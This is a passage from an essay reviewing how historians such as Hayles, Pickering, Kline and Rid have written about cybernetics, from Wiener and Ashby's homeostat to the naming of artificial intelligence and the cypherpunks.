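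Hayles thinks later waves of cybernetics kept parts of earlier ones. She compares these leftovers to the imitation stitches moulded into her Toyota's vinyl dashboard, which recall a time when dashboards had real ones. Archaeologists call such a feature a skeuomorph. Her example from cybernetics is homeostasis, which second-wave writers went on mentioning after it no longer explained much in their theories.

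The dates are less reliable than the table suggests. *N. Katherine Hayles and Humanist Technological Posthumanism*, a chapter on her work, gives 1943 to 1954 for the Macy conferences in its summary of the book, though Hayles's 1994 essay has the correct years, 1946 to 1953. Her argument doesn't depend on these dates. She made a more important error in the essay when she dated the start of the second wave to 1960. Her reason was that von Foerster's *Observing Systems* came out that year, but the book appeared in 1981, as she says in a later lecture. A historian could still defend 1960 as the start because von Foerster's laboratory was running by then.

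Hayles also redefined the third wave, which was virtual reality in 1994 but centred on artificial life by 1999. Land (2001), reviewing *How We Became Posthuman*, found the third wave the "least convincing" part of the book and thought complexity theory a more natural successor to cybernetics. The waves are useful for arranging ideas, but the people in them did not experience the transitions where Hayles puts them.

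### Wiener's divided loyalties

Hayles makes her best-known argument about a single person in *Liberal Subjectivity Imperiled* (1999), the book's chapter on Wiener. She argues that he tried to keep the liberal humanist subject while his theory led to the posthuman. The liberal humanist subject is her term for the idea of a person as an autonomous, rational self who owns and directs his or her own body. The posthuman is the view that replaces that self with one continuous with intelligent machines.

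Wiener described people, animals and machines by the messages that pass through them. One of his devices, a "hearing glove", turned sound into vibrations on a deaf person's fingers. If information flows define a person, it is hard to say whether the glove is separate from its wearer. Yet Wiener also wanted people to remain free and self-governing. Hayles says he dealt with this conflict by contrasting good, flexible machines that extend human freedom with rigid ones that crush it. In 1954 Wiener told an audience of physicians that automatic factories were coming and that people must not let machines become their masters, but he suggested little beyond this warning.

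Murphy reports that Hayles also reads Wiener's insistence that cybernetics stay out of non-scientific fields as an attempt at containment. That reading is possible, but Wiener also had a technical reason, since he thought the runs of social statistics were too short for his methods.

Hayles's close reading works better on Rosenblueth and Wiener's dispute with Richard Taylor over purpose. The two men had promised to judge objects by behaviour alone, yet they had to discuss what was inside a guided missile and Taylor's broken clock to tell them apart. Taylor missed this inconsistency, which anyone can check in the published papers. Hayles's suggestion that Wiener's physical clumsiness helped to make him careless of the body is much more speculative. She contrasts him with McCulloch, a dedicated experimenter who was more alert to what abstraction leaves out. But McCulloch and Pitts produced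 the idealised nerve cell, one of the main abstractions she criticises, so McCulloch's experimental skill evidently didn't prevent him from making the same mistake.

Hayles holds that novels bring out social and cultural issues that scientific papers hide, but critics have disagreed about her readings. Weiss finds them excellent. Murphy thinks the *Limbo* chapter reads like two essays joined together and points out that Hayles misquotes William Gibson's definition of cyberspace. Murphy also complains that Hayles leaves the future of the posthuman to male novelists, with little on race or gender. The novels are good evidence of what some writers feared or hoped for, but not of what Shannon or Wiener meant. Hayles chose the four late ones to fill the positions in a diagram, so they don't show how common those fears were.

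Weiss's main objection is philosophical. Hayles set out to undo the split between information and matter, but Weiss thinks she brings it back by repeatedly describing the body as noisy, resistant stuff that no description can capture. He also notes that she cheerfully describes herself in the cyberneticians' manner, with a "sleep agent" that wants to rest and a "food agent" that wants to go shopping.

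Hayles has since changed her emphasis. In *Detoxifying Cybernetics* (2022), a lecture published in the philosopher Yuk Hui's collection *Cybernetics for the 21st Century* (2024), she looks for a cybernetics free of its military associations. She now gives much attention to the chemist James Lovelock, who described the Earth as a self-regulating system, and to the biologist Lynn Margulis, who argued that complex cells arose when one microbe swallowed another without digesting it. Hayles rejects Maturana and Varela's claim that no information passes from the environment into an organism. She says that information does enter and that the organism transforms it.

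Hayles now defines cognition as the process of interpreting information "in contexts that connect it with meaning". This restores the link to meaning that Shannon left out, much as MacKay had wanted. But Hayles applies the definition to computers as well as to living things, and calls the mutual dependence of humans and computers "technosymbiosis". In 1999 she stressed that differences of embodiment limit how closely people and machines can join. The later definition gives the body less weight, and its success depends on whether a computer itself connects information with meaning or only processes it for someone who does.

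### Ashby's homeostat

Pickering summarises his case in an essay in Hui's collection. The early British cyberneticians Grey Walter and W. Ross Ashby worked in mental hospitals and did not think of the brain mainly as an organ of knowledge. Ashby wrote in 1948 that "the brain is not a thinking machine, it is an acting machine". Walter's small robots, called tortoises, steered towards lights and got round obstacles without a map of the room. Pickering takes such machines to express an ontology in which the world is too complex or changeable for anyone to know fully, so the brain's job is to adapt to whatever turns up.

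Pickering's central example is the homeostat. Ashby connected four electrical units so that each one's output fed the others. A needle on each unit showed how far it was from its resting point. If a needle went outside a safe range, a switch in that unit jumped to a new setting, which changed how the unit responded to its inputs. Ashby had chosen the settings at random, so nothing steered the jump toward a setting that would work. The switching continued until all four needles settled.

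Two units are enough to show the principle. In this example, each unit multiplies what it receives by its own setting, and the safe range is −10 to +10. Unit A is set to −1 and unit B to 2. If A's needle starts at 3, B goes to 6, A to −6, and B to −12, which is out of range, so B's switch jumps to a new setting. If the new setting is 0.5, the −6 from A moves B only to −3. A then goes to 3, B to 1.5, and A to −1.5, and the swings die away. If the new setting is 3 instead, the swings grow and the switch jumps again.

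Ashby's switches are usually said to have 25 positions each, which gives four units 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations. At one a second, a machine would need about four and a half days to try them all, though it can stop at the first that works. With thirteen units, a complete search would take some 47 billion years, more than three times the age of the universe. A brain therefore can't be one very large homeostat, and Ashby knew about this problem. At the ninth Macy conference he asked whether an organism could always find a balance with a highly nonlinear environment, and Julian Bigelow answered, "In general, no."

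Pickering traces the same pattern of mutual adjustment in other fields. Stafford Beer, a management consultant, tried to make a pond's ecosystem run a factory and later designed a feedback system for the Chilean economy. Gordon Pask built Musicolour, a light show that responded to a live musician and stopped responding when the playing became repetitive, so the musician had to try something new.

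The homeostat demonstrates that a machine can adapt to its surroundings without a model of them. Pickering goes further and infers that the surroundings are unknowable, which the machine doesn't demonstrate. Ashby knew the wiring of every unit, including those that stood for the environment, and could have worked out which settings were stable. He designed the adapting unit to work without that information.

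### Mirowski's objections and Pickering's reply

Philip Mirowski, a historian of economics, raised three objections in a review that Goodwin reports in *Is the Network a Brain?*. One is that Pickering ignores how much Beer resembles Friedrich Hayek, the free-market economist. Goodwin found Hayek in neither the index nor the references. The omission is odd because, as Lewis (2016) notes, several commentators believe that cybernetics helped to shape Hayek's view of mind and market as complex systems. Hayek concluded that governments should not plan an economy, whereas Beer went to work for Chile's socialist president, Salvador Allende. So the belief that nobody can fully know a complex system is compatible with very different politics. That is a problem for Pickering, who promises a political alternative in his subtitle, *Sketches of Another Future*.

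Mirowski also points out that the US Office of Naval Research funded the supposedly anti-establishment Pask for fifteen years. Pickering answers the charge of militarism partly by stressing his subjects' roots in psychiatry. Although Pask's funding does not make Musicolour a weapon, it weakens the contrast with American cybernetics.

The third objection is that the computer, the machine most people associate with cybernetics, is missing. *Cybernetics in Action* also notes this absence and suggests that Pickering may have left the computer out on purpose, to recover odder machines that lost out. The review also doubts that his opposition between representing the world and acting in it would hold for computing, since a program is a written description that also does something when it runs.

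Pickering has gone further than his critics in questioning what united his subjects. In *Pickering's Cybernetics* (2025), a talk to the Cybernetics Society, he recalled looking for the common essence of their writings and said this was a mistake, because each was doing his own thing. "I made up my own story of what they had in common," he said, and it covered only some of their work. None of them had even used the word "ontology". His account is consistent with Kline's thesis that cybernetics was several rival programmes.

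He still defends the story, arguing that it connects projects that would otherwise look unrelated and suggests new ones. His essay for Hui uses the example of the Colorado River, where the Glen Canyon Dam had starved the downstream sandbanks of sediment. In 1983 engineers released a great deal of water because they feared the lake behind the dam would overflow, and found that the artificial flood rebuilt the banks for a while. Pickering treats this as the start of a back-and-forth with the river, like a homeostat's. The example illustrates his idea well, but the engineers were acting in an emergency and needed no cybernetic theory to do it. Usefulness is a fair defence of a philosophy, but it isn't evidence of what Ashby or Pask believed. As history, Pickering's accounts of particular machines are more reliable than his claims about a shared outlook.

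### Did cybernetics remove the body?

Hayles says that cybernetics left the body out of its account of the mind, while Pickering describes a cybernetics in which the brain exists to act in the world. Much of this disagreement comes from whom each chose to study. Hayles built her case on Shannon and Wiener. Pickering said in 2025 that he had got "no joy, literally" from Wiener and found McCulloch baffling, so he dropped them. Hayles's evidence is compatible with his view, since MacKay, who wanted the definition of information to include the receiver, was British and kept his following in Britain.

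Their choice of evidence doesn't fully explain why Hayles and Pickering differ, because both discuss Ashby's homeostat. Hayles worked from the transcript of his Macy talk, in which he said that an organism dies if its essential variables go outside their limits, and compared the organism to an engineer watching a ship's dials. She reads the talk as expressing the fears of people who had just lived through a war, and a wish for stability above all. Pickering sees the homeostat as a machine that explores. The device supports both descriptions. Ashby fixed the safe range in advance, and the machine's only goal is to stay inside it, but it gets there by trial, without a plan.

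They also mean different things by a body. For Hayles, embodiment is a particular creature's flesh, place and history. Ashby could call one of his machine's four boxes the organism and the other three its environment, or the reverse, without changing how the machine worked. He put action back into the account of mind, but he hardly cared what the actor was made of.

Gregory Bateson appears in both histories, in Hayles's as a member of the Macy group and in Pickering's as one of the main figures. He used to ask his students whether a blind man's cane is part of the man. Hayles opens her chapter on Wiener with this question because answering yes implies that the skin is an arbitrary boundary and the person is a circuit through which information flows. In Pickering's terms, the same answer describes how the man and the cane together find a way along a street he cannot see.

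## The public career of cybernetics: Kline and Rid

Hayles and Pickering studied what cyberneticians wrote and built, but most people who used the word "cybernetics" learned it from magazines, novels and grant announcements. Ronald Kline and Thomas Rid studied its use in these sources. Kline wanted to know how an era came to be named after a technical idea of information. Rid traced the prefix "cyber-" from wartime gunnery to espionage on the internet.

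### How the age got its name

Kline spent most of fifteen years researching *The Cybernetics Moment* (2015) in archives, professional journals and the press. He sets out to explain, as his subtitle puts it, why we call our age the information age, and he begins with the use of information as a metaphor. In the 1950s biologists, psychologists and social scientists borrowed terms from Wiener and Shannon and described nerves or offices as if they carried information. Over time they dropped the "as if" and took information to be what brains, computers and organisations literally store and process.

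Wiener also described two industrial revolutions, a first that had transmitted energy and a second that would transmit information. Journalists and social theorists built on this account. Writing about the information society in the 1970s, the sociologist Daniel Bell defined information as "data processing in the broadest sense". People were using the word in at least thirty-nine senses in 1972, but popular talk gradually reduced it to bits moving through computer networks, a narrowing that Kline regards as a loss.

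In his review *Information, cybernetics and the second industrial revolution*, Thomas Swann finds that some of the book's own evidence counts against part of this account. The computer scientist Edmund Berkeley was already speaking of "storing information" in the late 1940s, when Shannon's definition was new. Swann therefore doubts that the everyday sense of "information" replaced the technical one. He thinks the two developed together, and that the success of the mathematics and of computers helped the everyday sense spread. This fits the dates better and is consistent with most of Kline's answer.

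### Encoding and filtering

Wiener and Shannon arrived at nearly the same measure of information in 1948, but for different purposes. In Kline's account, Shannon encoded signals to get them efficiently through noise, while Wiener filtered signals out of noise to predict what they would do next. David Auerbach's *A Coming of (Information) Age Story* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2017) identifies this contrast as the main theme of Kline's book.

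If a line carrying 0s and 1s flips one digit in ten at random, the sender could transmit every digit three times and the receiver could go by the majority. That cuts the error rate from 10% to 2.8% but triples the traffic. Shannon proved that far better codes exist. On this line, they can deliver up to about 0.53 useful digits per digit sent, with an error rate as low as the engineer likes. The limit is 1 minus 0.47, where 0.47 is the uncertainty, in bits, of a coin that lands one way 90% of the time.

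Wiener's engineer cannot control what the source sends and must estimate the signal from noisy readings and some knowledge of how much the signal and the noise usually vary. Suppose the signal varies around zero with an average squared size of 9, and independent noise adds 3. The best simple estimate multiplies each reading by 9/(9 + 3) = 0.75, so a reading of 8 becomes an estimate of 6. Wiener's full method applied this approach to a whole record of past readings and could also estimate future values.

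Shannon's method needs a cooperative sender, which rules out enemy pilots and most of nature. Wiener's approach therefore looked very promising for animals, which have to make sense of surroundings that nobody has encoded for them. But Shannon's engineers could design both ends of the line, and they got exact results. Auerbach thinks this is mainly why information theory outlasted cybernetics, whose legacy doesn't rest on any particular set of equations.

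### The fashion of the 1950s

Wiener's *Cybernetics* had sold more than 22,000 copies by the end of 1949, despite its mathematics. In a review with the same title as Kline's book, *The Cybernetics Moment, Or Why We Call Our Age the Information Age*, Karl Stephan reports that Kline attributes some of these sales to a "Hawking effect", after Stephen Hawking's *A Brief History of Time*, which many more people bought than read. Booksellers advertised Wiener alongside Isaac Asimov and Kurt Vonnegut. L. Ron Hubbard, the founder of Scientology, also took up cybernetics, and Wiener had his lawyer demand that Hubbard's Dianetics Foundation stop using Wiener's name. Shannon thought highly of Hubbard and helped put him in touch with McCulloch.

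According to Stephan, Kline's evidence suggests that in the 1950s foundations also greatly favoured grant proposals that mentioned cybernetics. This is good evidence of funders' tastes but weaker evidence of applicants' ideas, since anyone who noticed the fashion had a reason to use the word.

Social scientists were among the keenest borrowers from cybernetics, and Wiener did not treat them all alike. He wrote to the political scientist Karl Deutsch that societies communicate in more complex ways than machines but obey the "same grammar", and Deutsch cited the letter to support his own work. But when Wiener wrote to Herbert Simon and Charles Holt in 1954, he bluntly dismissed their economics. Swann's explanation is that Wiener objected to social scientists using the mathematics of cybernetics, but not its principles.

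### A rival name and a secret patron

The mathematician John McCarthy rejected the word "cybernetics". In 1955 he began planning a summer meeting at Dartmouth College on intelligent machines, and he named its subject "artificial intelligence". The links page *John McCarthy and the 'AI' schism from 'cybernetics'* (2024) reproduces part of a book review in which he says he chose the term partly "to escape association with 'cybernetics'". He thought the field's concentration on analog feedback was misguided, and he wanted to avoid having to either accept Wiener as a guru or argue with him.

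McCarthy told the story differently in *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987). He and Shannon had been collecting papers for a volume that Shannon insisted on giving the modest title *Automata Studies*. McCarthy found many of the papers pedestrian, so for the summer meeting he wanted "to nail the flag to the mast". The two reasons are compatible, but McCarthy was recalling both about thirty years later.

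The new name also separated the fields more sharply than it did the people. Shannon co-signed the Dartmouth proposal, and McCarthy listed von Neumann and Donald MacKay among the scientists he knew to be interested. All three had spoken at the Macy conferences. "Analog feedback" is a fair description of much of Wiener's work but a poor one of McCulloch's nerve networks, which used yes-or-no logic.

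The Central Intelligence Agency took an interest in cybernetics because of Soviet work in the field. Soviet critics had at first condemned it as a "bourgeois science", but researchers there took it up as Stalinism receded. Baltic Worlds' *the cybernetics scare and the origins of the internet* describes their plan to unite control theory, information theory and related fields in a single framework for nearly all of science. American officials feared falling behind, and in 1964 the agency helped found the American Society for Cybernetics.

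Kline's reviewers disagree about how large a part the CIA played in creating the society. Auerbach writes that the agency created it, while Moritz Ingwersen, in his review *The Cybernetics Moment* for the British Society for Literature and Science, calls the agency's role covert patronage. "Patronage" is the safer word, because the founders included not only John J. Ford, the CIA's specialist on Soviet cybernetics, but also people from IBM and the Atomic Energy Commission. Either way, the US government was reacting to a Soviet plan for one unified science while the American version was fragmenting.

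### Why cybernetics declined

Reviewers take somewhat different lists of causes from Kline's book. Put together, they come to six.

| Cause | What Kline points to |
|---|---|
| Weak results | Grey Walter's complaint that cybernetic theorems had rarely predicted anything new |
| A reputation as a fad | Science fiction, fringe groups and, later, the counterculture |
| Wiener's isolation | His position as an outsider to government and the military |
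| A change of generation | The founders died, and younger researchers were less sympathetic |
| Competition | Artificial intelligence took its place within computer science |
| Absorption | "Feedback" and "information" entered ordinary speech, and talk of an information society crowded out the parent word |

A reputation for faddishness cannot have damaged cybernetics by itself. The field had been associated with science fiction since about 1950, when the association helped to promote it. Something must have changed to make that association harmful, probably the lack of results. Absorption into other fields explains why people stopped using the word "cybernetics", but not why scientists came to think less of it. Wiener's 1951 break with McCulloch, which Conway and Siegelman emphasized so heavily, did much to isolate him but explains little else about the decline.

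### The disunity of cybernetics

Kline's more general explanation is that there was never one cybernetics to decline. The word covered several rival programmes, and people who adopted it had to choose between them. Kline (2017) extended this idea to the social sciences in a Cambridge seminar, *The Disunity of Cybernetics and the Digital*. In a 2020 article from that work, he compares four Americans who built cybernetic models (Simon, the psychologist George Miller, Deutsch and the sociologist Talcott Parsons) with Gregory Bateson, and asks what was at stake in each choice of model.

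Deutsch and Bateson both applied feedback to politics. In *The Nerves of Government* (1963), Deutsch treated a government as a steering mechanism. Its success depends partly on its lag, the delay before it acts on news, and its gain, the strength of its reaction. Suppose spending has been 100 above target for two years, the figures arrive a year late, and the government corrects each year by the full amount last reported. The gap between spending and target then goes from 100 to 0, −100, −100, 0, and 100, and never settles. If the government corrects by only a quarter of the reported amount, the gap shrinks toward zero, falling to 75, then 50, then about 31. In Deutsch's model, governments therefore do better with faster reports and steadier reactions.

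In a 1966 lecture, Bateson said he thought the Treaty of Versailles had changed international relations the way a person changes the setting on a household thermostat. The temperature of a house goes up and down all day, but a change in the setting matters more in the long run. The Allies had offered Germany generous terms to end the war and then imposed harsh ones, and distrust became the new setting. Better control would not have helped, because every later correction was made around the wrong setting. Anyone who tried to change it was also part of the system and could expect others to distrust him too.

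Both men used feedback, but they would have given a foreign minister quite different advice. This is good support for Kline's thesis, but it is limited because most large sciences look disunited when examined closely. Biologists who study proteins and biologists who count birds also use different models. For disunity to help explain the decline, Kline needs to show that cyberneticians could not build on one another's results, and judging by Walter's complaint, there were few results to build on.

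### What reviewers made of Kline

Benjamin Peters had waited ten years for such a history. In another review that shares the book's title, *The Cybernetics Moment, or Why We Call Our Age the Information Age*, he calls Kline's book "easily the leading American cultural and intellectual history of cybernetics". He mainly doubts Kline's view that present-day talk about information is poorer than what came before, because Kline describes the earlier talk in detail and the present talk hardly at all. Peters adds that a future historian might find unexpected riches in talk of "Big Data", as Kline did in the enthusiasms of the 1950s.

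Auerbach is more critical of the technical side. He objects to Kline's statement that Huffman coding, a way of compressing data without losing any, was integral to the MP3 audio format. He says the real innovation was to throw away sounds that the ear would not notice. Auerbach is right about the innovation, but MP3 does use Huffman coding as a last step, so Kline only misplaced the emphasis.

Kline's omissions matter more. Auerbach notes that Kline leaves out Cybersyn, the system Stafford Beer designed for the Chilean economy, and complexity theory, which Auerbach considers the closest successor to cybernetics. Kline can defend the first omission because his subject is the United States, but that defence doesn't cover complexity theory, whose best-known centre, the Santa Fe Institute, opened in New Mexico in 1984. If the ambitions of cybernetics survived there, part of the decline Kline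 describes was only a change of name.

### Rid's seven stories and the idea of myth

Rid began with a smaller puzzle, the origin of the prefix "cyber-", which many people credit to William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* (1984). In *Rise of the Machines* (2016), Rid goes back to Wiener and then forward through what his preface calls "seven distinct cybernetic narratives": wartime control, automation, cyborgs, the counterculture, virtual space, crypto-anarchy and cyberwar.

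Rid connects them through myth, a concept he takes from the German philosopher Hans Blumenberg. Blumenberg treats a myth as a story that people keep retelling and reworking because it helps them live with things they cannot control, rather than simply as a false belief. Most myths are about the past, but Rid thinks myths about technology are about a future roughly twenty years away. Heather Venable's *From Platforms to Control*, in The Strategy Bridge, quotes him describing such a future as "a hard fact that hasn't happened yet". When the date arrives and the machines disappoint, the myth "simply shifts its shape and escapes again into the future" (quoted in Danny Steed's *#Reviewing The Rise of the Machines*, also in The Strategy Bridge).

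The idea explains well why failed predictions did little to discredit the people who made them, but it doesn't separate good forecasts from bad ones. In 1976 the cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman expected computer networks to replace most mail, and they were right. The automated factories Wiener predicted arrived more slowly than he expected and without the mass unemployment he feared. Steed, who admires the book, worries that Rid's emphasis on disappointment could leave readers cynical about what engineers achieved.

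### The crypto-anarchists

Rid's chapter on encryption is a good test of his method, and *The Christian Science Monitor* published a long excerpt from it (Rid, 2016). The chapter centers on public-key cryptography, which lets two people exchange secrets without first agreeing on a secret key. In a toy version, the receiver publishes the numbers 33 and 3. To send the message 4, the sender raises it to the third power to get 64, divides by 33 and transmits the remainder, 31. The receiver, who has kept the number 7 secret, raises 31 to the seventh power and divides by 33, which leaves the original message, 4, as the remainder. An eavesdropper who works out that 33 is 3 × 11 can calculate the 7, but if the two primes have more than a hundred digits each, finding them is close to impossible.

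Timothy May, a physicist who had retired young from Intel, thought this mathematics would defeat governments. He expected that they would be unable to tax payments they couldn't trace or coerce people they couldn't find. He wrote a "Crypto Anarchist Manifesto" in 1988, and in 1992 he and some friends started a mailing list for people who called themselves cypherpunks. Members wrote remailers, programs that strip the sender's address from an email before passing it on.

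One of them, Ryan Lackey, moved to a disused anti-aircraft platform in the North Sea to run computers beyond the reach of any law. The business plan for his company, HavenCo, projected $25 million in profits in the third year. The company rented out about a dozen machines, and after three years Lackey had lost $220,000.

The chapter's new material comes largely from interviews with named participants, including Lackey and John Gilmore, who hosted the list. Rid could compare their memories with manifestos and messages from the time, so the chapter is reliable on what the cypherpunks believed, but its claims about where they got those beliefs are less secure. Rid writes that crypto-anarchy combined Wiener's vision of the machines with the optimism of Stewart Brand, who published the *Whole Earth Catalog*, a guide for the counterculture. He also draws "a direct line" from Timothy Leary, the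 psychologist who promoted LSD, to May.

Rid's own evidence complicates the picture. May told newcomers to "read the sources", by which he meant novels by George Orwell, John Brunner, Ayn Rand and Vernor Vinge, and one non-fiction work, an article on privacy by the cryptographer David Chaum. He listed nothing by Wiener. The group did have a personal link to cybernetics through Brand, who had taken up the subject partly through Bateson. May had read Brand's *Whole Earth Catalog* in 1970, and Brand came to one of the group's first meetings. But Brand strongly opposed online anonymity, the cypherpunks' central demand. Even the group's name was only indirectly connected to cybernetics, through a joke about "cyberpunk" science fiction.

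### Moonlight Maze and the word "cyber"

Rid uses different sources for his last narrative, about a series of intrusions called Moonlight Maze. Starting in 1996, someone broke into American military, research and university networks and stole enormous quantities of documents. Kirschenbaum (2016), in *Digging into the Archeology of the Future*, considers this the most extensively researched episode in the book. According to the Los Angeles Review of Books, much of it is based on interviews with American intelligence officials, many of them anonymous. Readers can't judge what these anonymous officials could have known or what they might have wanted to protect.

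Later evidence made part of the story easier to check. Some of Rid's sources had told him that the intruders later became Turla, a Russian-speaking group still active in 2016. *Penquin's Moonlit Maze*, a report published on Securelist, the research site of the security firm Kaspersky, describes how a redaction error in an FBI release helped Rid find David Hedges, a retired British administrator. Hedges still had a working server under his desk that the intruders had used as a relay. For about six months, it had recorded everything they typed. The logs showed in detail how they worked, but the investigators called the link to Turla circumstantial.

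None of this evidence connects the intrusions with Wiener. Venable's review suggests a better case for continuity, in the US Air Force. Wartime engineers automated the aiming of anti-aircraft guns. In the 1950s the Air Force built SAGE, a network that combined radar reports from across North America so that operators could direct interceptors. By the 1980s its engineers were putting computer-generated views inside pilots' helmets. All three projects had to get people and machines to react fast enough together. But they are linked through work on radar, computing and gunnery, very little of which depended on Wiener's book.

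Kirschenbaum makes the related objection that Rid overstates how new his story is, since scholars had already covered much of it. He says that key sections closely follow Fred Turner's *From Counterculture to Cyberculture* (2006). He also observes that Rid tells the history cybernetically, with hope and fear alternating like the two sides of a feedback loop. If so, some of the unity of the seven narratives comes from the way Rid tells them.

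Dated uses of a word can show who used it first, and Rid is right that Gibson did not invent "cyber-". To establish influence, a historian needs evidence such as Wiener's letter to Deutsch or May's reading list, which in this case points to novelists instead. Without such records, a historian relying on vocabulary can overlook influence or overstate it. Engineers kept developing feedback control after the 1950s but, as Stephan notes, largely stopped calling it cybernetics. Officials came to use "cyber" for almost any attack on a computer network, whether or not it involved feedback.
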